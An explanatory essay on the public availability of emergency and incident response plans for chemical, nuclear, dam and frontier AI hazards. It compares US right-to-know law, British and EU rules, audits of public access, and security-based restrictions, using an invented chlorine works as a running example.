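# Public Availability of Emergency and Incident Response Plans for Hazardous Technologies

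## What an emergency plan contains and who might read it

An emergency plan sets out who will do what if the safeguards at a hazardous site fail. Companies that run chemical works, nuclear power stations and oil installations prepare such plans, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) have more recently begun to do so. Emergency response is what remains when prevention and measures to reduce an accident's impact have both failed, and *Emergency Response Planning for Chemical Accident Hazards* (Doherty and Wood, 2015), a guide for European safety inspectors, ranks it below both.

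The people who carry out an emergency plan need to read it. It is much less clear whether nearby residents, reporters, or anyone else who asks should have it too, because a map that helps a fire crew find the chlorine would also help a saboteur.

### How planning for the neighbours became a duty

Two accidents shaped the modern law. The first, at a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy in 1976, prompted the European Community to legislate, according to IEEP's *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012). The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982* (1982), still called the Seveso Directive, required national authorities to ensure that someone drew up an emergency plan for action outside the factory. They also had to ensure that people whom an accident could affect knew the safety measures and the correct way to behave. The directive did not cover nuclear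 or military installations. A later amendment required that residents receive this information without having to ask for it, for instance by leaflet or notice board.

In December 1984 the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* refers to thousands of deaths, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is EPCRA?* puts the number of people killed or severely injured at more than 2,000. Soon afterwards, a chemical plant in West Virginia also had a toxic release. An archived government page, *EPCRA Statute, Regulations & Enforcement*, cites both releases as reasons Congress acted. In October 1986 Congress passed EPCRA, under which state commissions and local committees prepare for chemical releases.

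### Four documents

People use "the emergency plan" loosely for at least four different things.

The **on-site plan** is the plan that the operator, the company running the site, makes for its own premises and staff. (European law calls this the internal emergency plan.) In Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) require the operator to identify, by name or by post, who can start the emergency procedures, who takes charge on site and who deals with the local authority. For each foreseeable event that could lead to a major accident, the plan must describe what staff will do to control it and what equipment they will use. It must also cover how people on site will be warned and what they should do, how the local authority will get early warning, any training staff need, and the help the operator will give off site.

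*Emergency planning for major accidents* (1999), a guide by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes two commanders. A "site incident controller", typically the shift manager or supervisor, takes control at the scene, judges whether the event is or could become a major accident, and starts the plan. A more senior "site main controller" then takes over from an emergency control centre. An accident can develop before that handover, leaving the people on shift to respond by themselves. In the guide's example, a dropped drum loses its whole toxic contents through a sheared valve within ten minutes. The guide dates from an earlier version of the regulations, but the required contents of the on-site plan have hardly changed.

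The **off-site plan**, or external emergency plan, protects people and the environment beyond the site boundary. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the local authority to prepare one for sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances. It covers how responders receive the first warning and call each other out, who co-ordinates them, what they do for people outside the site, and how the public learns what is happening. The Health and Safety Executive wants the on-site and off-site plans to "dovetail", with each describing the help that one side will give the other. Both must also cover clean-up and restoration after the emergency.

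**Public safety information** is what residents are told in advance about the hazard, the alarm and what to do. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, requires a plain explanation of what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds, how the public will be warned and how they should behave. For the larger sites, it also requires a summary of the main accident scenarios and "appropriate information" from the off-site plan.

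An **incident response plan** is an organisation's procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from a failure. The term comes from computing, and AI developers use it for failures of their models as well as of their networks. The fullest description for AI is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Forum's account, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response and may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies. Preparation consists of response playbooks, escalation procedures tested by staff, and existing relationships with these outside parties.

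### An invented chlorine site

Suppose that a works on the western edge of Kelderby, a fictional small town, makes water-treatment chemicals and stores liquid chlorine in tanks. The nearest houses and a primary school are 400 metres away. Chlorine gas damages the lungs and is heavier than air, so a leak would spread along the ground towards anyone downwind. The four documents for the works might look like this.

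| | On-site plan | Off-site plan | Incident response plan | Public safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Operator | Local council | Operator's computing staff | Operator |
| Trigger | Gas detector alarm, or a worker's call | Operator's warning that gas may cross the fence | Signs of an intruder in the computers that run the valves | None; residents have it beforehand |
| Roles | Shift supervisor at the leak, works manager in the control centre | Police, fire, ambulance, council, hospital | Duty engineer, security lead, company lawyer | Each household looks after itself |
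| Alarm | Works hooter | Public siren, local radio | Calls to on-call staff | What the siren sounds like |
| Protective action | Shut the remote valve; gather upwind | Keep residents indoors or evacuate them; close roads | Disconnect the control network; work the valves by hand | Go indoors, shut doors and windows, turn on the radio |
| Contacts | Key staff, day and night | Duty officers' direct lines | Regulator, software supplier, investigators | Helpline and website |
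| Recovery | Account for staff, keep evidence, repair | Clean-up, medical follow-up | Restore clean systems, find the cause | How residents will hear the all-clear |

Suppose a hose fails at two in the morning while a driver is unloading a tanker, with the wind from the west. The shift supervisor shuts the remote valve, sounds the hooter, sends her four colleagues upwind, rings the fire service and sounds the public siren. The Health and Safety Executive advises the operator and emergency services to agree beforehand who may sound the siren, so that there is no delay. This is usually an employee of the operator, but at a works with no night shift it might be the first firefighter to arrive. The works manager drives in and opens the control centre, or a second one if gas has drifted over the first. The guide suggests that a site with a foreseeable toxic release may want two, to allow for the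 wind. In the town, the police close the road past the school, and the radio station repeats the advice residents have read on the leaflet, for which the Cheshire Fire Brigade's slogan was "Go in, Stay in, Tune in".

The hose failed mechanically, so nobody needed the incident response plan that night. If an intruder had opened the valve through the control network, the operator would have needed both that plan and the on-site plan.

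A resident needs only the last column of the table to act, but she cannot find out from it whether five people are enough for a night shift or whether the council has any buses.

### Who might read a plan, and what for

The regulator reads a plan to decide whether it is adequate. According to Doherty and Wood's guide, European inspectors do this by working through checklists and company documents, and by visiting to check whether the emergency responders are actually there and the sprinklers work. The guide draws on a 2012 workshop, where many countries thought that the operator's safety report, a separate document on hazards and controls, was not enough to judge the quality of emergency planning.

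Fire, police and ambulance crews use the plan as working instructions, so they need more detail than most other readers. In the Health and Safety Executive's guide, the maps in a control centre show where hazardous materials are, where the firewater mains run, which drains lead to a river, what type of foam is stocked and which entrances an accident could make unusable. They also mark nearby hospitals, nurseries and schools.

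A neighbouring firm would read the plan to learn what risks it faces. An accident at one works can set off another next door, which safety engineers call a "domino effect". British law requires the off-site plan to include arrangements for informing neighbouring sites, even those that the hazard regulations do not otherwise cover. The warehouse beside the Kelderby works could use the plan to decide where its staff should shelter.

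Residents need to know what to do in an emergency, and the leaflet mostly covers this. They can also use a plan politically, to challenge the arrangements made for them. A parent with the full off-site plan, for example, could ask why the school's evacuation depends on a coach depot that lies downwind. Residents in Britain have a limited say in the plan. The local authority consults members of the public it considers appropriate, often through councillors or a local liaison group, and the Health and Safety Executive suggests that a sub-committee of such a group might go through the off-site plan in detail. Consultation of this kind lets a few residents see the plan without making it public.

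Journalists and researchers can compare one site's plan with another's, or with what people actually did, which residents seldom have time to do. The Health and Safety Executive tells operators that after an accident, a plan will help them show an inquiry that they had prepared reasonably, but a reporter could also use the plan to show that they had not.

An attacker might also read the plan. The maps that guide a fire crew also show where the chlorine is and which safety equipment protects the town from it, and the staffing and contact lists show when the site is weakest and whose phone to tie up. A good deal of the argument over publishing plans depends on the factual question of how much of this an attacker could learn anyway, from a satellite photograph or by watching the site from the fence for an afternoon.

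### Before, during and after

An organisation can disclose its plan before an event, give notice of an event during or soon after it, and publish a review once investigators know the cause. These disclosures usually have different readers, and a company can be open about one but not the others. At Kelderby, the plan would exist years before the leak. The notice would be the supervisor's call at five past two and the fuller reports sent later to the authorities. The review might come out eight months later, with the finding that the hose was past its replacement date.

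The 1982 directive, which made off-site planning compulsory in Europe, already kept the three apart. Operators gave the authorities their emergency arrangements in advance. When a major accident occurred, they had to inform the authorities immediately, then report the circumstances, the substances involved, the data for assessing the effects and the steps they planned to prevent a recurrence. The European Commission kept a register of major accidents, with their causes and the experience gained, for member states to use in prevention. Very little of this was for the public. Authorities could use the information they obtained only for the purpose for which they had requested it. Residents were entitled to be told the safety measures and how to behave in an accident, but not to see the plans.

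In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction for AI between three terms that it says people wrongly use interchangeably. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, and it generally flows one way. Incident response is containing the incident and recovering from it in real time. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond. This seems right, since a company could report an incident on time without knowing how to stop it.

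The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so its preference for narrow definitions of a reportable incident deserves some caution. The distinction still holds, but it leaves out the response playbook. Incident reporting corresponds to the notice, and information sharing can spread the lessons of a review. A developer could publish its playbook, show it to a regulator or keep it secret, and the brief does not discuss which it should do.

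### Four views

There are four views on publishing the plan itself before any incident. Some people would publish plans in full so that those who bear the risk can check how others intend to protect them. Others would restrict plans to authorities and responders because operational details are more useful to an attacker than to a resident. A third group would write different versions for different readers, with the public version omitting details that residents do not need and an attacker could use. A fourth group thinks the text is weak evidence that a plan would work, whoever reads it, and would judge plans by exercises, which are rehearsals ranging from tabletop discussions to live drills.

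## The case for publishing plans in full

Advocates of publishing emergency plans in full usually appeal to a right to know. The phrase is in the title of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA), which made local chemical emergency plans in the United States available to anyone who asks.

Their case is partly practical. A plan gives jobs to people outside the operator and the fire brigade, such as a head teacher who must keep pupils indoors or a coach firm that must send drivers towards a gas leak. These people will do the jobs badly if they first hear of them when the siren sounds. Sunshine Week (2007), a project of American newspaper editors and open-government groups, quoted a county emergency co-ordinator in Iowa who was glad a reporter had asked for his plan, because people needed "more awareness on what to do during an incident".

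Advocates of full publication also appeal to fairness. Families next to a chlorine tank bear a risk that someone else created and profits from. On this view, the operator and the authorities owe all of them an account of what will happen if the tank fails, even those who never read it. President Clinton made a more practical argument in a 1995 memorandum, which the U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017) reprints alongside the Act. He called right-to-know protections "a basic informational tool" for communities making environmental decisions, and thought they gave businesses a strong incentive to prevent pollution. He was writing chiefly about the yearly toxic-release reports that the Act also requires, not about emergency plans.

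Finally, outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. The people who wrote a plan may overlook unclear passages because they know what they meant, and they may not know that a bridge on the evacuation route has closed. Sometimes just requesting a plan reveals a problem. When volunteers for Sunshine Week requested plans in January 2007, officials in Puerto Rico told one of them that most of the island's plans had not been updated since the 1980s. In Ashland, Massachusetts, a fire department official handed over the town's building code by mistake and could not find the emergency plan.

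Not all of these arguments require publishing the full text. Most residents can learn how to act from a good leaflet, and an honest summary might satisfy many of those who feel they are owed an account. Checking for errors does require the full text, because nobody can spot a bad route that an editor has cut out. The case for publishing the whole plan therefore rests mostly on the value of outside checking and on distrust of whoever would write the summary.

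### How the 1986 Act works

Congress gave the work to states and localities. Under section 301, each governor had six months to appoint a state emergency response commission, and a governor who failed to do so had to act as the commission. The commission divided the state into planning districts and appointed a local emergency planning committee for each.

The committee that writes the plan must include elected officials, police, firefighters, civil defence and first-aid staff, health, hospital, environmental and transport staff, operators of hazardous sites, community groups, and broadcast and print media. Anyone with an interest can petition the commission to change the membership. Each committee must also make rules that provide for public meetings on the plan, public comments, replies to those comments and distribution of the plan. On paper, media and community representatives therefore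 take part in the planning from the start, whereas in Britain the local authority only consults residents.

Section 302 determines which sites the plan covers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists extremely hazardous substances and sets a "threshold planning quantity" for each. An operator has 60 days to notify the commission and the committee once it holds more than this amount. To guard against delay, Congress set the threshold at two pounds for any listed substance until EPA published its own figure. States reported about 108,000 such sites for 2020 in response to a questionnaire that EPA sent out in October 2021 for its *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions*.

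Section 303 gave committees until October 1988 to complete their plans and requires them to review the plans at least once a year. It lists nine items that every plan must contain, and the list in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* was the same in March 2026. If the fictional chlorine works at Kelderby were in the United States, an outsider could use each item to check something.

| What the plan must contain | What an outsider could check at Kelderby |
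|---|---|
| Hazardous sites, transport routes for the substances, and nearby places that add to the risk or share it | Whether the planners know which streets the chlorine tankers use |
| Procedures for operators, emergency crews and medical staff after a release | Who closes the road past the school |
| A co-ordinator for the community and one for each site | Whether the co-ordinator has since retired |
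| Procedures for warning officials and the public | Who may sound the siren at two in the morning |
| Ways of detecting a release and judging which area and people it is likely to affect | Whether the area takes in the new housing estate |
| Emergency equipment in the community and at each site, and who is responsible for it | Whether the breathing apparatus is at the works or an hour away |
| Evacuation plans, including precautionary evacuation and alternative routes | Whether the coaches come from a depot downwind |
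| Training programmes and schedules | When the hospital's staff will next train |
| Methods and schedules for exercises | Whether anyone has a rehearsal in the diary |

A resident could probably learn from this plan whether the council has any buses. She might not learn whether five people are enough for a night shift, because Congress made the committee's off-site plan public but left the operator's on-site plan off the list of public documents. The public plan does include some on-site information, since the committee must describe the operator's procedures and equipment. According to EPA's *Emergency Planning*, the operator must give the committee whatever information it needs for this and report relevant changes at the site within 30 days.

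The committee sends its finished plan to the state commission, which reviews it and recommends changes to fit the plans of neighbouring districts. Federal response teams may comment if the committee asks them to. Section 303 gives neither the commission nor the response teams the power to reject a plan, so review by outside readers matters more than it would if a regulator had to approve the plan.

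Section 324 requires the plan to be open to the public during normal working hours at a designated place, along with safety data sheets, chemical inventories and the written notices that operators send after a release. Once a year the committee must publish a notice in local newspapers saying that these documents are available and where to read them. EPA interprets the section, in *Public access of Title III documents*, as binding both the state commission and the local committee for every document that each receives, so a resident can try either body. EPA's *EPCRA Section 324*, a handbook chapter for committees, suggests reading rooms and encourages websites, either as well as the newspaper notice or instead of it, although the Act mentions only newspapers.

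### What the public may not see

Congress let operators keep two kinds of detail from the public. One is a trade secret, which covers only the specific identity of a chemical. An operator that withholds the name must give the chemical's general class instead. It must also show that it has kept the name confidential, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that a rival could not readily discover the name by reverse engineering. Anyone may petition EPA to release the name, and a frivolous secrecy claim carries a $25,000 penalty. The operator must still give the name to a doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency.

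The other is a chemical's location on the site. Operators file a yearly inventory, the "Tier II" form, listing the amount, storage method and location of each hazardous chemical. If the operator asks, the commission and the committee must withhold the location. At Kelderby, the public copy would show that the works has chlorine, roughly how much and in what sort of tank, but not where in the yard the tank stands. The wording in the U.S. Code seems broad enough to keep the tank's location out of the public copy of the plan as well.

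The rest of the form is public. A person can request it in writing for a named site, and the commission or committee has 45 days to respond. Sunshine Week wrongly told readers that Tier II reports are not made public.

Section 324 contains no exception for terrorism or national security. The limits that Congress set in 1999 apply to off-site consequence analyses, which estimate how far a release could travel and are separate from the committee's plan. But Section 324 gives the public only a right to read the plan at a particular place during office hours, which is not much use to people who work those hours. It does not expressly entitle them to a copy, and it does not require anyone to put the plan online.

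Enforcement is weaker still. Under section 326, any person may sue the head of EPA, a governor or a state commission for failing to provide "a mechanism for public availability of information". This list of defendants does not include local committees, although most people would go to them for the information. A resident whose committee refuses her request would have to argue that the state has no working mechanism, or rely on her state's public-records law.

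### What the surveys of committees found

Several surveys by or for EPA have found middling compliance among the local committees. Researchers who polled 1,151 committees for EPA in summer 1994 judged that a quarter complied strictly with the law and did more than it required. Another 55% were highly or mostly compliant, while 21% were inactive or defunct, more often in rural counties.

EPA's *2008 Nationwide Survey of LEPCs* (2008) found that 58.7% of the local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) that replied had reviewed and updated their plan in the past year, as the Act requires all of them to do. Two-thirds advertised their meetings to the public. Fire or hazardous-materials crews sat on 93.2% of the committees and police on 90.7%, but community groups and the media were less common than the emergency services, hospitals and industry. Of the committees that replied, 8.8% had not met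 that year, most often because their members lacked interest. Only 939 of the 2,357 committees that EPA could reach by e-mail replied, and committees that never meet are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, so the figures for all committees were probably worse.

In 2008, EPA asked committees which plans responders would use in a chemical accident, and let them choose more than one. Just 54.3% chose their own plan, while 56.5% chose a plan written by another emergency organisation and 46.5% expected responders to co-ordinate with a plan from the chemical site. In many districts, then, residents could exercise their right to read the public plan and still be reading one that responders would not use.

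Fifty states and two territories answered the 2021 survey of state commissions. States had set up more than 4,000 local committees in the early years. In the survey, they reported 2,554 as active, 635 as inactive and 601 as having unknown status. Some of the decline came from mergers into regional committees. But EPA counted a committee as active if it had done any one of several things in the past year, such as answering requests for Tier II information.

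The same survey found that 327 committees, or 8.6%, had no emergency plan 35 years after Congress required them to write one. States did not know whether another 451 had one, and one state could not say whether its committees still existed. States mostly blamed a shortage of people and money. Almost half of the commissions had the equivalent of one full-time employee or less.

Nearly half of the committees, 1,844, had put chemical accidents into an "all-hazards" plan that also deals with events such as floods and storms. That makes sense for a small county, but it can complicate public access, because an official has a reason to hesitate before releasing a plan that also covers terrorism. Homeland security was part of 77.5% of the plans in 2008. *1999 Nationwide LEPC Survey* (Starik, Adams and colleagues, 2000), which surveyed 2,106 committees, had put the figure at 40.3%, but EPA warned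 against close comparison because the methods differed.

### What happened when people asked

The best evidence on how officials respond to requests is the Sunshine Week audit. Over two weeks in January 2007, reporters, student journalists and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, made 375 requests at 363 local offices in 36 states and Puerto Rico. They described themselves only as interested citizens and asked for a copy of the plan. Officials supplied 166 plans in full (44%) and 73 in part (19%), and refused 136 requests (36%).

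Whether volunteers got the plan depended heavily on the region, and sometimes on which official handled the request. Offices in the South gave out the full plan 63% of the time and refused 23% of requests. Offices in New England and the Mid-Atlantic states refused 46%. Twelve offices each had visits from two volunteers, and some of them gave the plan to one and refused the other. Most plans were free, but a county attorney in Maryland quoted one reporter $1,714, largely for the hours the attorney would spend deciding what to remove.

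Officials who refused often cited terrorism. An emergency director in North Andover, Massachusetts, let a reporter read the plan online but wrongly believed that the USA PATRIOT Act had ended public access. Some officials who refused cited state law, such as Connecticut's exemption for emergency plans. Sunshine Week replied that federal law overrides the exemption, but this is less certain than it claimed, because under section 321, EPCRA does not pre-empt any state or local law. The separate federal duty might still apply despite a state exemption, and four other Connecticut offices handed over their plans in full.

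Asking for a plan could also draw attention to the requester. Officials wanted to know the reason for the request in 54% of cases. In Mississippi, an emergency manager had the sheriff run a criminal background check on a reporter and told the FBI about him before giving him the plan. In Ohio, police approached another reporter as she sat in her car writing notes about a refusal.

The audit has weaknesses. Its sponsors were press and open-government groups with a stake in the result, a quarter of the requests came from four New England states, and word of the audit spread among officials while it was under way. The volunteers also wanted copies, and an office that offered to let them read the plan on site might fairly claim to have met section 324. These weaknesses don't make it likely that offices generally obeyed the law. The figures are nearly twenty years old, though, and many more plans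 may be online now than the 48 the volunteers found there.

### A right that few people use

Hardly anyone asks to see the plans, which is awkward for the right-to-know view. Sunshine Week itself described the plan as "seldom-requested". An emergency official in Ohio wrote to colleagues that one request was "odd", though not illegal, and a county manager remarked that his office had seen "the same weirdo yesterday". If nobody reads the plan, nobody learns from it what to do or finds its mistakes. The committee still has to keep it open for inspection, even if the only person who comes to see it is an attacker.

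Defenders of full publication argue that the number of requests for a plan understates its public value, because a single reader can help a whole town. A reporter can print what she finds, for example, and a head teacher can change the school's arrangements. Defenders also argue that those responsible for a risk have a duty to account for it even if few people ask, just as courts keep their public galleries open when nobody attends.

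Supporters of full publication can also argue that the authorities are partly responsible for the low demand. A resident has to see a notice in the back of a newspaper, take time off work, find the right office and perhaps explain herself to a deputy. Access was easier where officials had removed these obstacles. In Ontario County, New York, where the plan was already on the web, a reporter got a free copy in two minutes. This seems to be the supporters' best reply, although it cannot show how many residents would read a plan if they could do so from home.

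It is harder to believe that planners are careful just because someone might read their plans. If that were true, it is unlikely that 327 committees would have had no plan in 2021. Most of them probably needed staff more than scrutiny, and a right to inspect plans doesn't help a committee that has nobody to write one. Whether openness makes sites measurably safer is a separate question, and it can't be answered by counting requests.

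The Iowa co-ordinator responded differently to the lack of interest. He told the reporter that he hoped to send the plan to organisations and the public over the following months, without waiting for them to ask. That goes beyond what section 324 requires and takes staff time that many committees do not have. In the 2021 survey, 17 states told EPA that they lacked the funding to help their committees explain chemical risks to the public.

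## The case for restricting plans to authorities and responders

Supporters of restricting emergency plans want to keep the operational details confidential, but few want residents to be ignorant of what to do. When the British government took chemical sites' safety reports out of public view in 2001, it stressed that neighbours would still receive safety instructions.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advised by the government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, explained in *Guidance for Local Authorities and Metropolitan Authorities on National Security considerations* which details could help an attacker and why. The list includes tank positions, staffing levels and the actual volume in the tanks, which shows how much damage an attack could do. HSE also worried that someone who knows the command structure might infiltrate it, and that someone who knows the rendezvous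 points and road blocks could obstruct the emergency services. At Kelderby, an attacker who had read which road the ambulances would use could block it before releasing the chlorine.

Plans also contain commercial and personal information that needs protection. A rival might work out a company's output from the stocks listed in its plan, and plans include many people's home and mobile numbers. Hardly anyone objects to withholding the phone numbers. In a lawsuit over two American dams, the campaign group that wanted the emergency plans did not appeal against the removal of personal contact details. Commercial secrecy is more contentious, partly because companies care about it so much. Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues report in *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public* that when British regulators tried out public summaries of safety reports with nine sites, several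 operators were as concerned about commercial secrets as the regulators were about security. In a later consultation, some companies told HSE that only people living in the zone around a site should receive information about it.

### Candour with a regulator

Supporters of restriction also argue that a company will admit more to a regulator than to its neighbours. Suppose the works manager at Kelderby doubts that five people can shut the valve, account for everyone and staff the control centre at night. He might say so, and ask for help, in a plan that only the inspector and the fire service will read. If the local newspaper will read it too, the company's lawyer will probably remove the admission because it would look terrible in court after a leak, and the fire service would lose the warning as well.

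The British evidence for this is indirect. Durling and colleagues, who worked for the regulators, found that while the government kept safety reports secret, some operators did not mark commercially confidential passages because they knew the public would never see the reports. Few reports mentioned reassuring features such as wide gaps between buildings to stop a fire spreading. These operators seem to have written for inspectors without considering how neighbours would react, but that doesn't show that they disclosed more weaknesses than they would have in public reports.

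There is also reason to doubt that companies are frank with regulators, who can prosecute them, whereas neighbours can only embarrass them. The law dictates much of a plan's content, whoever reads it. The candour argument is more convincing for things an operator could easily leave out, such as the manager's doubts about the night shift or an honest account of a rehearsal that went badly.

### America's reading rooms

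In the 1990s EPA required about 15,000 sites with chemical hazards to file risk management plans. Each plan included the operator's off-site consequence analysis, which covered the worst case and estimated how many people lived within range. EPA designed an electronic form so that it could post all the plans on the internet. The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a site to attack. In response, EPA posted the plans without the analyses.

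EPA had never posted the analyses on its website, but the Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records. Anyone could still have requested the whole electronic database and put it online. Congress prevented this in August 1999 by passing the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999).

Congress exempted the analyses, and any ranking of sites based on them, from freedom-of-information requests for a year, and permanently if the government issued rules on access within that year. Officials and contractors who wilfully disclose an analysis without permission face a fine but not prison. Each site counts as a separate offence, and total fines are capped at $1 million a year. Approved researchers can obtain the data but are also banned from passing it on. A company may publish its own analysis, and officials are then free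 to disclose it too. Congress also required most operators to hold a public meeting within six months to explain their plans to local people, and to certify to the FBI director that they had done so.

The government then assessed the terrorist risk and the safety benefits of disclosure, and set the permanent rules in Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). The rules were still in force in August 2026, according to *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* in the eCFR, the government's online rulebook. They give the public four ways to access off-site consequence analysis information.

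| Where a person looks | What she can find | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's online database | The assumptions behind an analysis, such as wind speed, length of release and safety systems; not the distance or the population | None |
| Online address checker | Whether an address might be in the danger zone of at least one site | None |
| Federal reading room | Full analyses for up to 10 sites a month anywhere in the country, plus those that could affect her own district | Identification and a signature; no photocopies |
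| Local emergency planning committee | Full analyses for sites that could affect the district, if the committee chooses to show them | No photocopies; the committee need not ask who she is |

The two agencies wanted to let people read individual analyses while preventing anyone from assembling the whole collection. At ten sites a month, one person would need 125 years to get through the original 15,000. Visitors may take notes, which could end up online, but the agencies expected handwritten figures to be slow to compile and to carry less authority than a government document. They also thought that criminals would avoid dealing with an official in person. They justified some loss of openness partly on the grounds that public pressure on companies takes years to make sites safer, whereas a terrorist could use the data on the day it appeared.

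The same concern with bulk collection explains why US rules let officials share what a company has reported but restrict copies of the report itself. If the Kelderby works were in the United States, a local official could tell a parent, aloud or in a letter, that the gas might reach the school, but he could be fined for giving her a photocopy of the page on which the company reported this. She could still read the committee's own emergency plan in full.

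Hardly anyone visits the reading rooms. The government set up 55 of them, and EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 request to renew the paperwork, reports a total of 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. None of the several state and local agencies that EPA contacted for an earlier renewal had recorded a visit. EPA says this is partly because a "Right to Know" website has made the trip unnecessary, but the procedure must also put some people off. Most rooms require an appointment, and visitors have to give their name, telephone number and the sites they are interested in. In 2008 the Department of Justice asked for at least seven days' notice for the rooms it ran. These obstacles may well deter attackers as well as parents who might otherwise drop in, and the visitor figures can't show how many of either stayed away.

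### Britain's safety reports

Britain's restriction was simpler and went further. Regulations made in 1999 required the environment agencies to keep public registers of major-hazard sites, including the safety reports for the most dangerous sites, of which there were about 430. Safety reports are separate from emergency plans but can contain much of the same material, including emergency procedures and the consequences of possible accidents.

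The government intervened when the registers had only just begun to fill. On 28 November 2001, the minister, Stephen Byers, announced in a written parliamentary exchange that he had directed the regulators to keep all safety reports off the registers because of the attacks of 11 September (Miller and Byers, 2001). He called this "a temporary measure" that would give officials time to remove sensitive passages and put the amended reports back.

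The direction was still in force more than twelve years later because, according to Durling and colleagues, a ban on everything spared the government, the regulators and the companies from deciding what to withhold at each site. That task had already proved "almost intractable" when the 1999 regulations came in. Even for people who think some secrecy is necessary, this is a weakness of blanket secrecy, because officials who never have to justify withholding a particular page have little reason to find out whether they could release it.

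The direction has probably lapsed. The European Commission made clear that it would not accept a blanket ban after the Seveso III directive took effect in June 2015, and the British regulators expected the direction to end then. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* replaced the regulations under which Byers had acted, and they require the authorities to publish basic facts about every site, including online. People can request more under Britain's environmental information law, according to HSE's *Public information on establishments subject to COMAH 2015*. The government can still withhold particular details for security reasons, but it must consider them case by case.

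HSE likewise advises councils to decide case by case what to release from off-site emergency plans. It says councils should generally be able to release an overview, and accepts that local residents have a particularly strong interest in knowing that a site is safe. But it advises councils to withhold details that could help someone plan an attack or disrupt the response.

### How dam plans became protected

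If a dam fails, the people downstream need to know whether the water will reach them and how soon. An inundation map shows this, along with the towns and power stations in the water's path. American agencies have kept these maps and the accompanying emergency plans from the public mostly by refusing requests under the Freedom of Information Act and defending the refusals in court.

On 19 September 2001, the environmental group Living Rivers requested flood maps for the areas below the Hoover and Glen Canyon dams. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the group hoped the maps would show why some dams should be taken out of use. The Bureau of Reclamation, which holds the maps, refused. Its head of security, Larry Todd, told a court that terrorists could use the maps to choose the most damaging target. He added that they could also use the flood travel times on the maps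 to plan a sequence of attacks, for instance on the bridges people would need to escape.

To accept this argument, the judge had to rely on an exemption that Congress had written for another purpose. In *Living Rivers, Inc. v. US Bureau of Reclamation*, Campbell (2003) rejected the claims that the maps were internal personnel material and that they would reveal law-enforcement techniques. She still ruled for the Bureau, under an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life.

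Other agencies adopted general policies against release. After September 2001, the Army Corps of Engineers barred the release of flood maps for its dams. FERC, the federal commission that licenses private hydroelectric dams, keeps "critical energy infrastructure information" from general release. By 2008, it was including the emergency action plans that dam owners send it in that category.

In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies could not use the exemption for personnel rules to protect information about infrastructure, as they had for decades. Justice Alito agreed with the result but suggested that agencies use the law-enforcement exemption instead, since preventing crime is part of enforcing the law. An appeals court took up his suggestion in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*, a case about Amistad and Falcon, two dams on the Mexican border.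 Kavanaugh (2014) held that the agency running the dams could withhold the maps and parts of the emergency action plans. He reasoned that criminals could use the plans to obstruct a rescue or hinder an investigation into why a dam had failed.

The agency had some evidence of a threat. The Department of Homeland Security had issued an alert about an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam. The traffickers had reportedly warned some residents to leave. But Kavanaugh did not think an agency would always need such evidence. It only had to reasonably estimate that someone could misuse the information, and he expected agencies "ordinarily" to succeed in protecting maps and emergency plans for critical infrastructure. Under that standard, a court can uphold secrecy without considering how much the document would help people downstream.

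Withholding a map of the flood zone is also harder to justify than withholding the position of a chlorine tank. A family below a dam may need the map to know whether they are in danger, whereas the family near the Kelderby works can shelter without knowing where in the yard the tank stands.

### Whether secrecy hides weak plans

The strongest objection to restricting plans is that it also protects bad plans, as the border dams illustrate. PEER, the group that sued, speaks for public employees who raise environmental concerns. It said the agency had acknowledged outside reviews that found both dams in "urgent" need of repair. Yet the agency withheld more than 75 inundation maps, an expert report on Amistad Dam and much of the emergency plans, including the guidance on judging how serious an emergency is. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that PEER was representing Robert McCarthy,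 the agency's former chief lawyer. The agency had dismissed him in 2009, three days after he reported allegations of waste, fraud and abuse, including that the dams' poor condition endangered the public.

PEER was a party to the dispute and its account is one-sided, but Kavanaugh, who ruled mostly against it, also described the expert report as discussing possible structural defects in Amistad's foundation and embankment. The agency withheld the report as confidential advice, which American law protects largely so that officials and their advisers can be frank with one another. Kavanaugh sent the issue back to the lower court to establish whether Mexican officials had helped write the report. In the meantime, people living below the dam could not read the report or the full plan for a collapse.

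Supporters of restriction reply that a competent regulator can find a weak plan and is better placed to do so than a resident. *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003) explains that British regulators have to reach a conclusion on every safety report and give it to the operator. They work from an assessment manual and technical criteria. Unlike a resident with a copy of the plan, an inspector can also walk round the Kelderby works at night, ask for the staff rota and compare it with the rota at a similar site.

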